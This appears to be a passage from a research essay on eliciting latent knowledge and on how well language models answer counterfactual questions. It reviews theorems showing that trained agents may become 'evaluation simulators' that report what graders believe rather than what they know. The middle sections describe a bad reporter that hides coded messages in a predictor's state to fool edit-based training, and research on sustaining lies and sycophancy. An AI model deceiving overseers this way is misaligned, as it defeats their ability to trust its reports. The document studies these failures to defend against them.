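Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the vault's owner both reason with Bayesian networks, but with different variables. The reporter has to fill in the owner's variables, which it could do in two ways.

The direct translator computes each of the owner's variables from the predictor's variables. To locate the diamond, it searches the predictor's record of what occupies each point in space. The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and works out what the owner would conclude from them. If a thief has left a convincing fake on the pedestal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

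Training may not favour the direct translator. The owner can grade answers only in scenarios she understands, for instance when a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. In those scenarios her conclusions are true, so both reporters give the same answers and score equally. If she makes a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

Counterfactual questions don't distinguish the reporters either. When asked whether the camera would have shown a diamond without tampering, the human simulator answers as the owner would. If she can see the tampering, she knows the answer, and both reporters answer correctly. If she can't detect it, she assumes the camera would have shown what it did show, so the human simulator answers yes. The human simulator might need considerable counterfactual skill to predict her reasoning, but its answer would still be false.

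A natural remedy is to have someone better informed grade the answers. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label the footage. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this observer scores badly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) applies a similar principle to language models, and describes how to train an honest persona on data from another model. That other model sees both a biased and an unbiased set of instructions and knows which set produced each response. A reviewer who saw only the response would not know this, so the persona can't score well just by predicting what such a reviewer would write.

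Christiano and colleagues don't think better graders solve the problem in the worst case. A reporter could simulate an observer who checks all hundred flaws. It would then match the operator's labels throughout training, but it would miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

### Honest and truthful answers

Friedl and colleagues turn this informal argument into theorems. They use causal influence diagrams, which are causal Bayesian networks with three kinds of variable. Chance variables describe the environment, decision variables represent the agent's choices, and utility variables represent what training rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent sees that variable before it chooses. The variables it sees are called observable for that decision, and all others are called latent.

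A latent variable can become observable. Astronomers first inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so the planet was latent for them. It became observable for Johann Galle when he found it with a telescope in September 1846.

Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for how the environment really works and another for how the agent believes it works. An answer about a variable Y is truthful if it gives Y's actual value. An answer y is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ,

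Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o),

where o is what the agent observes and Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's own model.

Honest answers can be false for different reasons. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time. If he trusts them and they wrongly signal offside, his call is honest but untruthful, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who never make mistakes, but he thinks they have taken bribes. If he overrules them, his call is also honest but untruthful. He has all the information he needs but lacks a good model of where it comes from.

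### What the capability threshold marks

Theorem 4.1 of the paper contains a capability threshold that applies when the agent's observations settle the value of Y, so that anyone who had the true model and saw the same things would be certain of it. This holds for the second referee but not the first. The theorem states that, for some level of regret δ\*, any agent whose regret stays below δ\* under every intervention always guesses Y correctly.

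The proof builds on Richens and Everitt's result that an agent with low regret has an approximately correct causal network. Friedl and colleagues add up the errors in that network across Y and all the variables upstream of it. They find that the agent's probability for any value of Y, given its observations, is off by at most Kδ, where δ is the regret and K is a constant that depends on the environment. The true model gives the correct value a probability of 1, so the agent gives it at least 1 − Kδ. If

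δ < 1 / (2K),

this is more than one half, and no other value can be as probable. With K = 10, for example, any regret below 0.05 is low enough. The constant grows with the number of upstream variables, and with the rarity of the observations that the agent has to interpret.

Past this threshold, the honest answer is also the true one, so developers who can reliably reward true answers will reward exactly the honest ones, even though they can't see the agent's beliefs.

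That differs from the threshold claim. Low regret under interventions is a rung-two ability, and the agent that bets on the two coin machines has it without any view on what would have happened. An agent that crosses the threshold gains accurate beliefs, but it may not report them. Friedl and colleagues use the threshold in a later proof to show that an agent knows the truth while saying something else.

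### Why correct feedback is not enough

In one example, an AI learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether a piece of code is correct. The engineer labels simple code perfectly but would miss a subtle fault. An honest AI and an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer the engineer would mark correct, therefore give the same answers on simple code. When code contains a subtle fault that the AI detects, an honest AI says the code is incorrect, while an evaluation simulator says it is correct.

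| Code | In training? | Engineer's label | Honest AI | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and correct | yes | correct | correct | correct |
| Simple with an obvious fault | yes | faulty | faulty | faulty |
| Subtly faulty | no | correct | faulty | correct |

The training data can't tell the two apart, and they disagree only on the code for which the engineer needs help.

Theorem 5.1 shows that if the engineer makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that always acts optimally is an evaluation simulator. For example, if the engineer overlooks a certain kind of fault 70% of the time, then answering "correct" when that fault is present earns the reward with probability 0.7, and answering "faulty" earns it with probability 0.3, so the best policy is to answer "correct". Unpredictable mistakes are much less harmful. If the engineer mislabels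 a random 10% of all code, the true answer still earns the reward 90% of the time.

This theorem suggests that greater capability doesn't necessarily bring honesty. A weak agent that hasn't noticed the engineer's blind spot would report such faults, while a stronger agent that has noticed it would not.

Theorem 5.2 shows that training may produce the evaluation simulator even with perfect labels throughout training. It assumes that the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, training may output any of the agents that act optimally on the training data. (A procedure that continues until an agent reaches a certain score is not indifferent between an agent that reaches it and one that falls short.) With perfect labels, "say what is most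 probably true" and "say what the evaluator thinks" have the same optimal policies in training. An agent that pursues the evaluator's approval everywhere is therefore optimal in training, so an indifferent strategy may output it.

The evaluation simulator in this proof has a correct causal model of the whole environment. The proof would still hold if the simulator also had the correct structural equations and could therefore answer every counterfactual question about that environment. Under these assumptions, counterfactual skill is not enough to ensure honest reporting.

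The conclusion depends heavily on the indifference condition, however, and follows almost immediately once that condition is granted. The theorem also gives no estimate of how likely the bad outcome is. Friedl and colleagues conclude more broadly that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee honesty. But such a strategy need not be indifferent, because the learning algorithm may itself favour some solutions over others. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, point to evidence that gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, favours simple functions. Training might therefore favour honesty if it is simpler than simulating an evaluator. The paper also cites experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some, but not all, of its errors.

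Christiano and colleagues had already looked for reasons to expect such a preference, and found a possible exception to each.

- **Simplicity.** The direct translator doesn't need a complete model of a person, so it may be simpler than the human simulator. But it becomes more complex as the predictor grows, and the human simulator doesn't.
- **Speed.** The predictor has already worked out what happened, which should save the direct translator time. But a thief may rig the camera before it is clear whether he will take the diamond. By then the human simulator can already tell that the owner will think the diamond is safe, so it can answer first.
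- **Consistency.** The owner could compare answers across many similar scenarios and penalise suspicious patterns. But a bad reporter may learn to look consistent by whatever checks she can apply. Christiano and colleagues admit that this objection is far from watertight, and that some check might give the direct translator a large advantage.

The other assumptions of Friedl and colleagues mostly make elicitation easier than it would be in practice. The agent and the developers share one set of variables, every question refers clearly to one of them, and the evaluator judges by a correct model of the world. If honesty isn't guaranteed even then, it is hardly guaranteed when the predictor uses concepts that its owner lacks. But the paper also restricts questions to the values of variables. Questions about causal structure or counterfactuals might expose an evaluation simulator, but only if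 someone could grade the answers in situations where the evaluator is wrong, because the simulator passes any test that the evaluator grades by what she believes.

### Matching counterfactuals between two models

One way to grade such answers is to test independently whether a translation between two models is correct. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, considered a test he calls counterfactual correspondence. Under this test, one model corresponds to another if matching changes to the two have matching consequences.

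Suppose a thief, a missing diamond and a low reading on the pedestal's weight sensor always occur together. The predictor has three variables, a, b and c, that also always agree. In the correct translation, a stands for the thief, b for the diamond and c for the sensor. A translation that swaps the thief and the sensor fits every observation equally well, but it fails when we edit the predictor's variables. If we set b to "missing" in a run where nothing happened, c changes and a does not. Under the swapped translation, this would mean that removing the diamond makes a thief appear and leaves the sensor reading unchanged, which the owner knows is wrong.

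The owner's causal beliefs may be mistaken, and the test would then penalise a predictor for having more accurate ones. Demski suggests averaging the penalty over all the causal models the owner considers possible, weighted by their probability.

A more basic problem is that a system may reason about causes without simulating them. In the world, the diamond affects the sensor. But a predictor that infers a theft from a low reading computes in the opposite direction, from the sensor to the diamond. If we change its estimate to "diamond present", the recorded sensor reading stays low. A correct translation would then fail the test, because the predictor doesn't compute events in the order they happen.

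Counterfactuals can also mislead as a test of knowledge. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that someone knows a fact only if they would not have believed it if it were false. Demski objects with an example in which a predictor sees the first domino in a row fall and correctly expects the last to fall. If someone had intervened to hold up the last domino, the predictor would still have expected it to fall, so under a causal reading of Nozick's test, the predictor did not know that it would. Demski prefers to ask how closely the belief and the fact are statistically related.

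### Editing the predictor and questioning the reporter

Demski's next step was to let the reporter show what an edit should look like. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for ways of eliciting latent knowledge, which drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe his as the only prize-winning entry of its kind. It works roughly as follows:

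1. The owner takes a scenario, such as one in which the diamond obviously stays in the vault, and chooses a fact to change. She might ask for the diamond to be gone.
2. The training procedure looks for the smallest edit to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter say that the diamond is gone.
3. It recomputes everything in the predictor that depends on the edited part.
4. It resets the reporter, which now has no memory of the edit, and the owner questions it about the new state. Training penalises answers that don't fit the change she asked for.

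This closely follows Pearl's three steps, with the predictor's state as the result of abduction, the edit as the action and the recomputation as the prediction. The approach is attractive because the owner decided where the diamond was, so she knows something the footage doesn't show. If the edited predictor still forecasts footage of a diamond, a human simulator will conclude that the diamond is safe, and the owner can penalise it. She could do this even for scenarios far too complicated for her to understand.

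The Alignment Research Center describes two ways this could fail. One is that the reporter's answers may depend on facts scattered across the predictor. For instance, a predictor might store a long list of claims in its own internal language, in the order it detected them. It may then be impossible to define an edit that moves the diamond and leaves everything unrelated unchanged.

The other problem is that the edit may be fake. A bad reporter could use one small part of the predictor's state as a signal. As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates the owner. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message, such as "pretend that the diamond is gone", and simulates an owner who believes it is gone. Writing the message takes a much smaller edit than moving the diamond in the predictor's state, so the search for the smallest edit selects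 the message. The reset doesn't help because the message is in the predictor, not the reporter's memory.

A cruder trick is to make the edit larger than necessary, so that the theft shows up in the footage. Simulating the owner then gives the right answers. A penalty on large edits discourages this, but the bad reporter may gain more from the trick than it loses to the penalty.

There are several possible repairs, and each makes cheating harder without ruling it out.

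| Repair | Why it might work | How a bad reporter could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise a reporter that always looks in the same place | A message needs a place where the reporter can find it | It can spread its messages over many places |
| Add random noise after the edit | Noise garbles the message | It can repeat the message; the noise may also change real facts and so hurt the direct translator more |
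| Add noise and charge for every part that the edit changes | A message that survives noise takes up space | If facts are scattered, a genuine edit may cost even more |
| Let one reporter make the edit and another answer | The second does not know the first one's code | Both may learn the same code, or the second may crack it |
| Compress the edited state before a second reporter sees it | Compression should discard anything irrelevant to the questions | A bad answer doesn't show which reporter cheated, so training penalises both and favours messages that survive compression |

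Compression looks like the most promising of these, since any message would have to be hidden in details that affect the prediction. The Alignment Research Center looks for methods that work however training shapes a model, so it rejects a method if it finds one plausible counterexample. A developer with a real system might accept a method that made cheating harder than honesty.

The fake edit matters for the threshold claim because it takes so much counterfactual skill. The bad reporter has to understand what the owner wanted to change and work out how a person who knew about the change would answer every further question. A reporter without that skill would give itself away. So Demski's method may well need a reporter that is good at counterfactuals, but that skill doesn't make the reporter honest.

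### The same skill in concealment

Predicting what an evaluator will conclude does not always require counterfactual reasoning, the third rung of Pearl's causal ladder. An evaluation simulator often needs only to predict a verdict from the evidence the evaluator will see, which is a first-rung task (association). Telling a single lie requires predicting what someone will believe after hearing it, which is a second-rung task (intervention).

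Keeping up a lie is harder. Suppose the vault's AI claims the diamond never left, and the owner asks what the weight sensor read at midnight and why the doors locked soon afterwards. The AI has to work out what the sensor would have read if the diamond had stayed, and find a reason for the locked doors that doesn't involve a thief, without contradicting anything she already knows. This is a rung-three problem, and an AI that is bad at such problems will sooner or later contradict itself. That could make its latent knowledge easier to elicit than a more skilled model's.

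Research on deception supports part of this argument. *AI Deception* (2025) lists capabilities that deception depends on, including world-modelling, which it describes as building causal simulations of reality, and theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and intend. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) likewise argues that strategic deception requires a model to represent other people's beliefs and how to influence them, as well as to understand its situation and pursue goals. These claims are conceptual, but there is some experimental evidence. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Hagendorff found that GPT-4 could carry out deception strategies, while an older version of GPT-3 failed even in simple scenarios. In a game in which one player is secretly a killer, O'Gara found that GPT-4 escaped detection more often than smaller models. But these models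 are several years old, and they differ in so many ways that the comparisons can't show which ability made the difference.

Psychologists have found mixed evidence on whether children's lying is linked to understanding other people's beliefs. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* summarises research in which children who understood that other people can hold false beliefs were more likely to lie. Those who could reason about what one person believes about another's beliefs were better at keeping their lies consistent. In *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) also found a link between false-belief understanding and lying to help someone else, among 109 children aged three to five. However, in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues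 (2021) tested 97 children three times, about four months apart, and found that false-belief understanding did not predict how their lying developed. Simpler abilities did predict it, such as holding back an impulse and understanding that what people know depends on what they have had access to. These studies are not direct evidence about language models, but they suggest that it may take little skill to lie and more to avoid getting caught.

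A model may be able to conceal what it knows without having a reason to, and developers may be able to use its understanding of evaluators to get better answers. Harris and colleagues attach a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, they describe an ideal evaluator that the model has never encountered and hope the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

In one experiment, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The reward for correctly rejecting an answer was always 1. The reward for wrongly agreeing with the user was s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The prompt described the evaluator by stating s. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator with s = 0, and the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average,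 compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled descriptions. Results varied widely across the nine training runs. Six learned to respond strongly to the description, and the other three stayed about as sycophantic as the original model.

In another experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. The model treated opposing political requests even-handedly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The original model, also asked for unbiased articles, did so in 82.0% of cases, so the labels offset only part of the damage from the biased training.

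These results show that a model can sometimes extrapolate from flawed evaluators to a better one, but the arithmetic experiment required only a small extrapolation. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it, so the model had practised giving honest answers under the stricter evaluators in its training data. Anyone can check one-digit addition, so the model also reported nothing that its evaluators could not check.

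The Alignment Research Center considered a similar plan in its contest, with a series of increasingly careful evaluators, and saw two ways it could fail. The model might learn to simulate an evaluator who is better than any in training but still misses some kinds of tampering. If each example carries a label for its evaluator, the model might instead learn what training examples with each label tend to look like, and behave unpredictably when given a label that no real evaluator could qualify for. In both cases, the model could be very good at working out what different evaluators would conclude, but its owner still wouldn't know whether to believe its report about the diamond.

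## How well language models answer counterfactual questions

Counterfactual skill can serve as a sign that a model's knowledge is ready to elicit only if that skill can be measured. Researchers have built many tests of causal reasoning since 2023, but the results are hard to interpret. Two research groups tested the same model on one benchmark and got scores of about 50% and 84%. On other benchmarks, a model can answer many of the questions labelled "counterfactual" without reasoning about what would have happened if something had been different.

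### CLadder

In 2023 Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a program that writes yes/no questions about cause and effect. It picks a story, a causal graph and some probabilities, puts them into words, and calculates the correct answer. The questions cover all three rungs of the causal hierarchy.

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, reprint an item about a drug and freckles. Among patients whom nobody assigned to the drug, 18% take it anyway and 30% have freckles. Among patients assigned to the drug, 59% take it and 29% have freckles. Does taking the drug increase the chance of freckles? Comparing people who take it with people who don't could mislead, because something unobserved may affect both. The assignment gets round this. It raises the share of people who take the drug by 41 percentage points and lowers the share with freckles by 1 point. If it can affect freckles only through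 the drug, the effect of taking the drug is about

(0.29 − 0.30) / (0.59 − 0.18) ≈ −0.024.

This is negative, so the correct answer is "no".

The freckles question is on rung two. CLadder's counterfactual questions include deterministic ones, in which fixed rules instead of probabilities decide whether an event would have happened.

Yu and Zhou cite early scores of 62% for GPT-4 and 44% for the first LLaMA model, where guessing gives about 50%. Newer models do much better. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used the program to write 9,866 new questions. GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% of them correctly when it could reason first.

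### Shortcuts in the questions

Clarke and colleagues doubt that such scores reflect causal reasoning. CLadder builds its questions from templates, which leave patterns in the answers. Many questions about average effects give the chance of the outcome without the cause, then the chance with it, and then ask whether the cause raises that chance. Anyone can answer these by comparing the two numbers, without looking at the causal graph. For one category of questions, the answer to "does X affect Y" is always no.

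To test how well a model could do using such patterns, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. Its inputs were features such as the question's length, certain words in it and a few of its probabilities. It cannot reason about causes, but it answered 86.8% of the questions correctly, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol did without reasoning (84.4%). The researchers also trained four open-weight language models on published CLadder questions. After 16,000 examples, the models' scores rose from between 52% and 64% to above 94% on new questions. CLadder has been widely copied online, so commercial models may also have been trained on its questions.

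Clarke and colleagues then deleted parts of the questions. When they removed the description of the causal graph and its background conditions, the scores of five frontier models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance, although the answers could no longer be calculated.

These deletions are weaker evidence than they seem, because a good reasoner can beat chance on an incomplete question by guessing sensibly. In one CLadder question, an alarm rings for 42% of people who don't drink coffee and 66% of people who do. Someone who saw only the 66% might still guess that coffee raises the chance, because 66% is fairly high. Someone who didn't see the graph would probably assume that nothing else interferes.

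Sensible guessing doesn't explain the effects of tiny changes to a question, though. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all of about 100 attempts. When Clarke and colleagues removed the word "hard" from "hard-working", it got the question wrong almost every time. It answered a nearly identical question about different things correctly only 8% of the time, even with no words removed. Both questions are on rung one, so this fragility isn't limited to counterfactuals.

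The shortcuts fail on one category of CLadder questions, deterministic counterfactuals, where the random forest scored 48.6%, no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 scored 70.1% on these questions without reasoning and 94.0% with it. These scores are better evidence of counterfactual skill than its overall score, although a classifier with other features might find a shortcut here too.

### Replacing meaningful words

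A model can also answer from common knowledge. If it learned in training that smoking causes cancer, it can answer a question about smoking and cancer without using the numbers in the question. To measure this, Yu and Zhou replaced the meaningful words in 1,500 CLadder questions with symbols such as X1 and kept the graph and the probabilities. They tested five open-weight models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. The models had to answer yes or no immediately, without reasoning first.

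| Rung | Accuracy with the original words | Accuracy with symbols | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| Doing | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
| Imagining otherwise | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 |

Counterfactual questions seem to depend less on familiar words than questions about interventions do. Yu and Zhou suggest that this is because much of a counterfactual question's wording describes the factual and imagined worlds, and the symbols leave that wording in place. A simpler explanation is that the models' scores had less room to fall. They were only 6 points above chance on the counterfactual questions and lost almost half of that margin, whereas they were about 12 points above chance on the intervention questions and lost nearly two thirds, and on rung one the models were already guessing.

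The replacement also introduced errors into some questions. In the printed version of the freckles item, freckles become X3 in the data, but the final question is about X2, so the original answer no longer applies.

Yu and Zhou found much larger drops on two tests of common sense. Nine models with at least 70 billion parameters lost about 30 points on CRASS and 18 on e-CARE. But the questions in those tests rely on their nouns to convey the causal structure, so replacing every noun removes information that any reasoner would need.

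Models that reason before they answer seem to depend less on familiar words. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, lost 3.2 points on CLadder, while the nine large models that answered at once lost an average of 6.7. In the tests by Clarke and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.1% on questions with nonsense words and 95.2% on questions whose causal links contradict common sense. If GPT-5.5 uses shortcuts on CLadder, they can hardly depend on what the words mean.

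### Inferring the background, or only following the premise

The first step of Pearl's procedure, inferring the hidden background from what happened, connects counterfactual reasoning with latent knowledge. Many questions labelled counterfactual don't require this step. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, call a question causally naive if a calculation from a lower rung of the causal ladder gives the right answer.

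Suppose a 70-year-old patient took one drug, and we want to know how likely she would have been to recover on another. If her age is all we know, the answer is just the recovery rate of 70-year-olds given the other drug. If we also know that she didn't recover on the first drug, we need the full procedure, because we have to work out what this suggests about her condition before we imagine the other treatment.

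Dai and colleagues wrote a program, UniCo, that generates 18 types of causal questions, six for each rung. When it generated intervention and counterfactual questions freely, 57.9% of them were causally naive. The share was 35.6% for questions about the probability of an outcome if a cause were changed, given some evidence about what happened, and 73.5% for questions about how much a treatment affected the people who received it.

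A model's score depends heavily on the share of causally naive questions in the test, so a higher score may mean only that the test contains more of these easier questions. On questions about the probability of an outcome, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B answered 44.0% of the causally naive ones correctly and 12.1% of the rest. At these rates, it would score about 24% on a test in which 36% of the questions were naive, and about 41% if 90% were.

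UniCo includes two counterfactual types that are never causally naive. One concerns necessity, such as how likely it is that residents who left a building when a smoke alarm sounded would have stayed without the alarm. The other concerns sufficiency, such as how likely it is that a shopper who got no discount and bought nothing would have bought something with a discount. Conditional probabilities generally don't determine the answers, for the same reason that trials of two treatments don't determine how many patients a treatment harms. Dai and colleagues therefore add hidden background variables to each causal model and use them to calculate the exact answer.

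The answers to these questions are numbers, so guessing rarely works. GPT-5.4-mini correctly answered 31% of the questions about necessity and 40% of those about sufficiency, compared with 68% of those about ordinary conditional probabilities. But its scores did not fall steadily from one rung of the causal ladder to the next. It scored 52% on one counterfactual type and only 33% on a set of yes/no questions about which variables to adjust for when estimating an effect. Random guessing would average 50% on the yes/no questions, which suggests that something other than causal skill, such as the answer format, lowered the score.

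Accuracy also depends on the form of the question. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 35.4% of UniCo's questions in symbols, 19.8% of those written as stories and 16.1% of those written as computer code. Part of this gap arises because more than a quarter of the symbolic questions are yes/no questions about graphs, which have no counterpart in the other forms. Without them, the score for symbols would be about 28%.

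### CounterBench

CLadder and UniCo cover all three rungs, whereas CounterBench contains only counterfactual questions. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) designed it to test whether models can apply formal rules rather than rely on what they already know. The published version has 1,200 yes/no questions that use invented words such as "Ziklo" in place of real events. Half the answers are yes, and each question involves five to nine events.

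In a basic question, with letters replacing the invented words, X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on along a chain that ends in Y. The solver must say whether Y would occur if X had not. It would not, because each event depends on the one before it. In a conditional question, X and V1 together cause V2, and a chain leads from V2 to Y. The solver is also told that V1 was observed. Y would not occur without X here either, because V2 needs both causes. Since V1 is given, the solver has nothing hidden to infer.

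Some questions come closer to requiring an inference. In a "backdoor" question, V1 causes X, and V1 and X together cause V2. If X happened, V1 must have happened too, and V1 would still have happened if someone had then prevented X. But if V2 needs both causes, it can't happen without X, so the model can answer without inferring V1. Judging by these examples, CounterBench mostly tests whether a model can follow a changed premise through a long chain of rules.

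Chen and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. With no special instructions, most scored about 50%. Some didn't distinguish between questions. GPT-4o mini, for example, gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories, so it got exactly half of those questions right.

Chen and colleagues then instructed the models to list the causal links and known facts, work through Pearl's three steps, and finally check their reasoning. With these instructions, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 51.9% to 91.8%, and GPT-4o's from 52.8% to 89.4%. Older models gained little or nothing. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 58.9%, and the still older Davinci-002 stayed at about 50%.

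DeepSeek-V3 had the same weights with both prompts. It could carry out the reasoning, but it did so only when the prompt set out the steps. Counterfactual skill may itself need eliciting, so a low score from a plain prompt is poor evidence that a model lacks it.

### Chance scores from strong models

Clarke and colleagues tested seven OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.6 Sol, on CounterBench and asked for one-word answers. They ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without reasoning. Every score was between 48.6% and 52.2%. Yet Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, measured GPT-5.5 at 83.6% on the same benchmark. Other models show similar gaps.

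| Model | Tested by | Conditions | Score on CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chen and colleagues | plain question | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | Clarke and colleagues | one-word answer | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o | Chen and colleagues | step-by-step procedure | 89.4% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Clarke and colleagues | no training on CLadder | 50.4% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Dai and colleagues | no extra causal training | 68.3% |
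| GPT-5.5 | Clarke and colleagues | one-word answer, no reasoning | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Clarke and colleagues | one-word answer, medium reasoning | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Wang and colleagues | comparison of six frontier models | 83.6% |

A lack of time to think can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning made no difference to GPT-5.5 in the tests by Clarke and colleagues. A faulty answer key can't be the whole explanation either. If the key were random, no model could score far above 50%, but DeepSeek-V3 reached 91.8%.

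The wording is a more likely cause. Dai and colleagues class CounterBench's questions as ambiguous. They have definite answers only if "X causes V1" means that V1 happens if and only if X does. In ordinary English, V1 might have had another cause, so we couldn't say whether V1 would have happened without X. A model that takes this looser reading can't express the uncertainty in a yes/no format, and may give the same answer to every question of a certain form. Having the model turn each statement into a rule removes most of the ambiguity.

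*CausalT5k* (2026), another benchmark, avoids this problem by allowing a third answer, "conditional", for counterfactuals that the stated facts leave open. For instance, if two causes were each enough to bring about an event, removing one might not prevent it. Answering yes or no to such a question is a mistake, whereas CounterBench takes marks off for not choosing one or the other.

Ambiguity could explain the chance scores, but so could an error in how the testers extracted the answers, and accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell which. Knowing how often GPT-5.5 said yes would help. A lack of counterfactual skill is the least likely explanation, because the model scored 94.0% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, which require similar logic.

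High scores on CounterBench are also hard to interpret. Clarke and colleagues' random forest scored 79.1%, so many of the answers must be predictable from the wording of the questions. Clarke and colleagues attribute this score to knowledge carried over from CLadder, which is odd, because the same classifier was at chance on the CLadder questions that most resemble CounterBench. Wang and colleagues' six frontier models scored between 76.7% and 85.7%, and four of them were within about 2.5 points of the random forest.

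### Questions without a correct answer

Formal benchmarks state all the relevant rules. People also ask counterfactual questions for which they have to supply the rules themselves, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular. Wang and colleagues collected 220 of these questions, on science, technology, history and society, from websites such as Quora and the xkcd series *What If*.

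These questions have no single correct answer, so Wang and colleagues score the explanation. GPT-5.4 breaks each response into claims, draws a graph of the causal links between them, and checks what share of the links the response itself supports. It also grades the response against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of that share and the grade.

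| Model | Final score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 |

Four smaller models scored between 40.8 and 44.4. The most common fault in weak responses was a missing or unsupported causal step.

The scores seem fairly robust. A different judge, Claude Sonnet 5, ranked the six models in the same order, and responses that merely restated the question got 6 points. But the scores aren't percentages of correct answers. The check on causal links tests whether the response states a connection clearly, so a false explanation could pass. A score of 65 also doesn't mean a model fails on a third of the questions, since no one has shown what an expert would get.

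To answer these questions, the model has to start from a changed premise and use general knowledge to work out the consequences. This also requires little inference from particular facts to a hidden background. A procedure like the one that greatly improved DeepSeek-V3's results on CounterBench raised GPT-5.5's score here by only 1.4 points. The procedure gives a model steps for applying rules, but the hard part here is knowing which rules matter.

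Wang and colleagues also compared the rankings with an index of general capability from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Their own benchmark ranked the six models almost exactly as the index did, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical order. For CounterBench the correlation was 0.37. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the comparison shows a problem for the weakest version of the threshold claim, which depends on a counterfactual score adding something to a measure of general ability. When the two measures rank models differently, the cause could be a special skill or just quirks of the test.

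### What models can learn

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo showed in 2025, using a controlled task, that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, can learn to infer hidden noise and reuse it when answering a counterfactual question. For example, suppose y is 2x plus some noise, and we observe x = 1 and y = 5. The noise must be 3, so if x had been 4, y would have been 11.

Training can also improve language models' accuracy on more varied questions. Dai and colleagues trained three small models on 66,603 UniCo questions with worked solutions. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on new UniCo questions rose from 25.1% to 53.0%, while the larger Qwen3-32B scored 34.9% without this training. The gains differed by question type.

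| Type of counterfactual question | Share causally naive | Qwen3-8B before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect that goes through an intermediate variable | 90.1% | 7.1% | 42.7% |
| Effect that doesn't | 88.8% | 13.2% | 50.7% |
| Effect on the people treated | 36.8% | 20.9% | 55.3% |
| Probability of an outcome, given evidence | 26.6% | 20.6% | 34.7% |
| Sufficiency of a cause | 0% | 21.6% | 40.4% |
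| Necessity of a cause | 0% | 18.5% | 36.9% |

Accuracy rose 34 to 38 points on the question types with the largest shares of causally naive questions, and 14 to 19 points on the others. So the training probably taught general methods of causal calculation more than inference about the background. But accuracy roughly doubled on questions about necessity and sufficiency, which have no known shortcut from a lower rung of the causal ladder.

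The improvement carried over to some other tests. On Executable Counterfactuals, a benchmark that presents its problems in both code and words, Qwen3-8B rose from 60.1% to 80.4%. On CounterBench it gained only 4 points.

Dai and colleagues also trained the models on a narrower set of questions, an existing dataset made from CLadder, which had a different effect. The small model Olmo-3-7B improved from 58.2% to 77.1% on CounterBench. But on Executable Counterfactuals, it fell from 59.9% to 50.5%, and Qwen3-8B fell from 60.1% to 36.6%. A real gain in counterfactual skill would probably not hurt performance on other counterfactual questions so much. More likely, the models learned habits that suit yes/no questions in CLadder's style, which fits the warnings of Clarke and colleagues.

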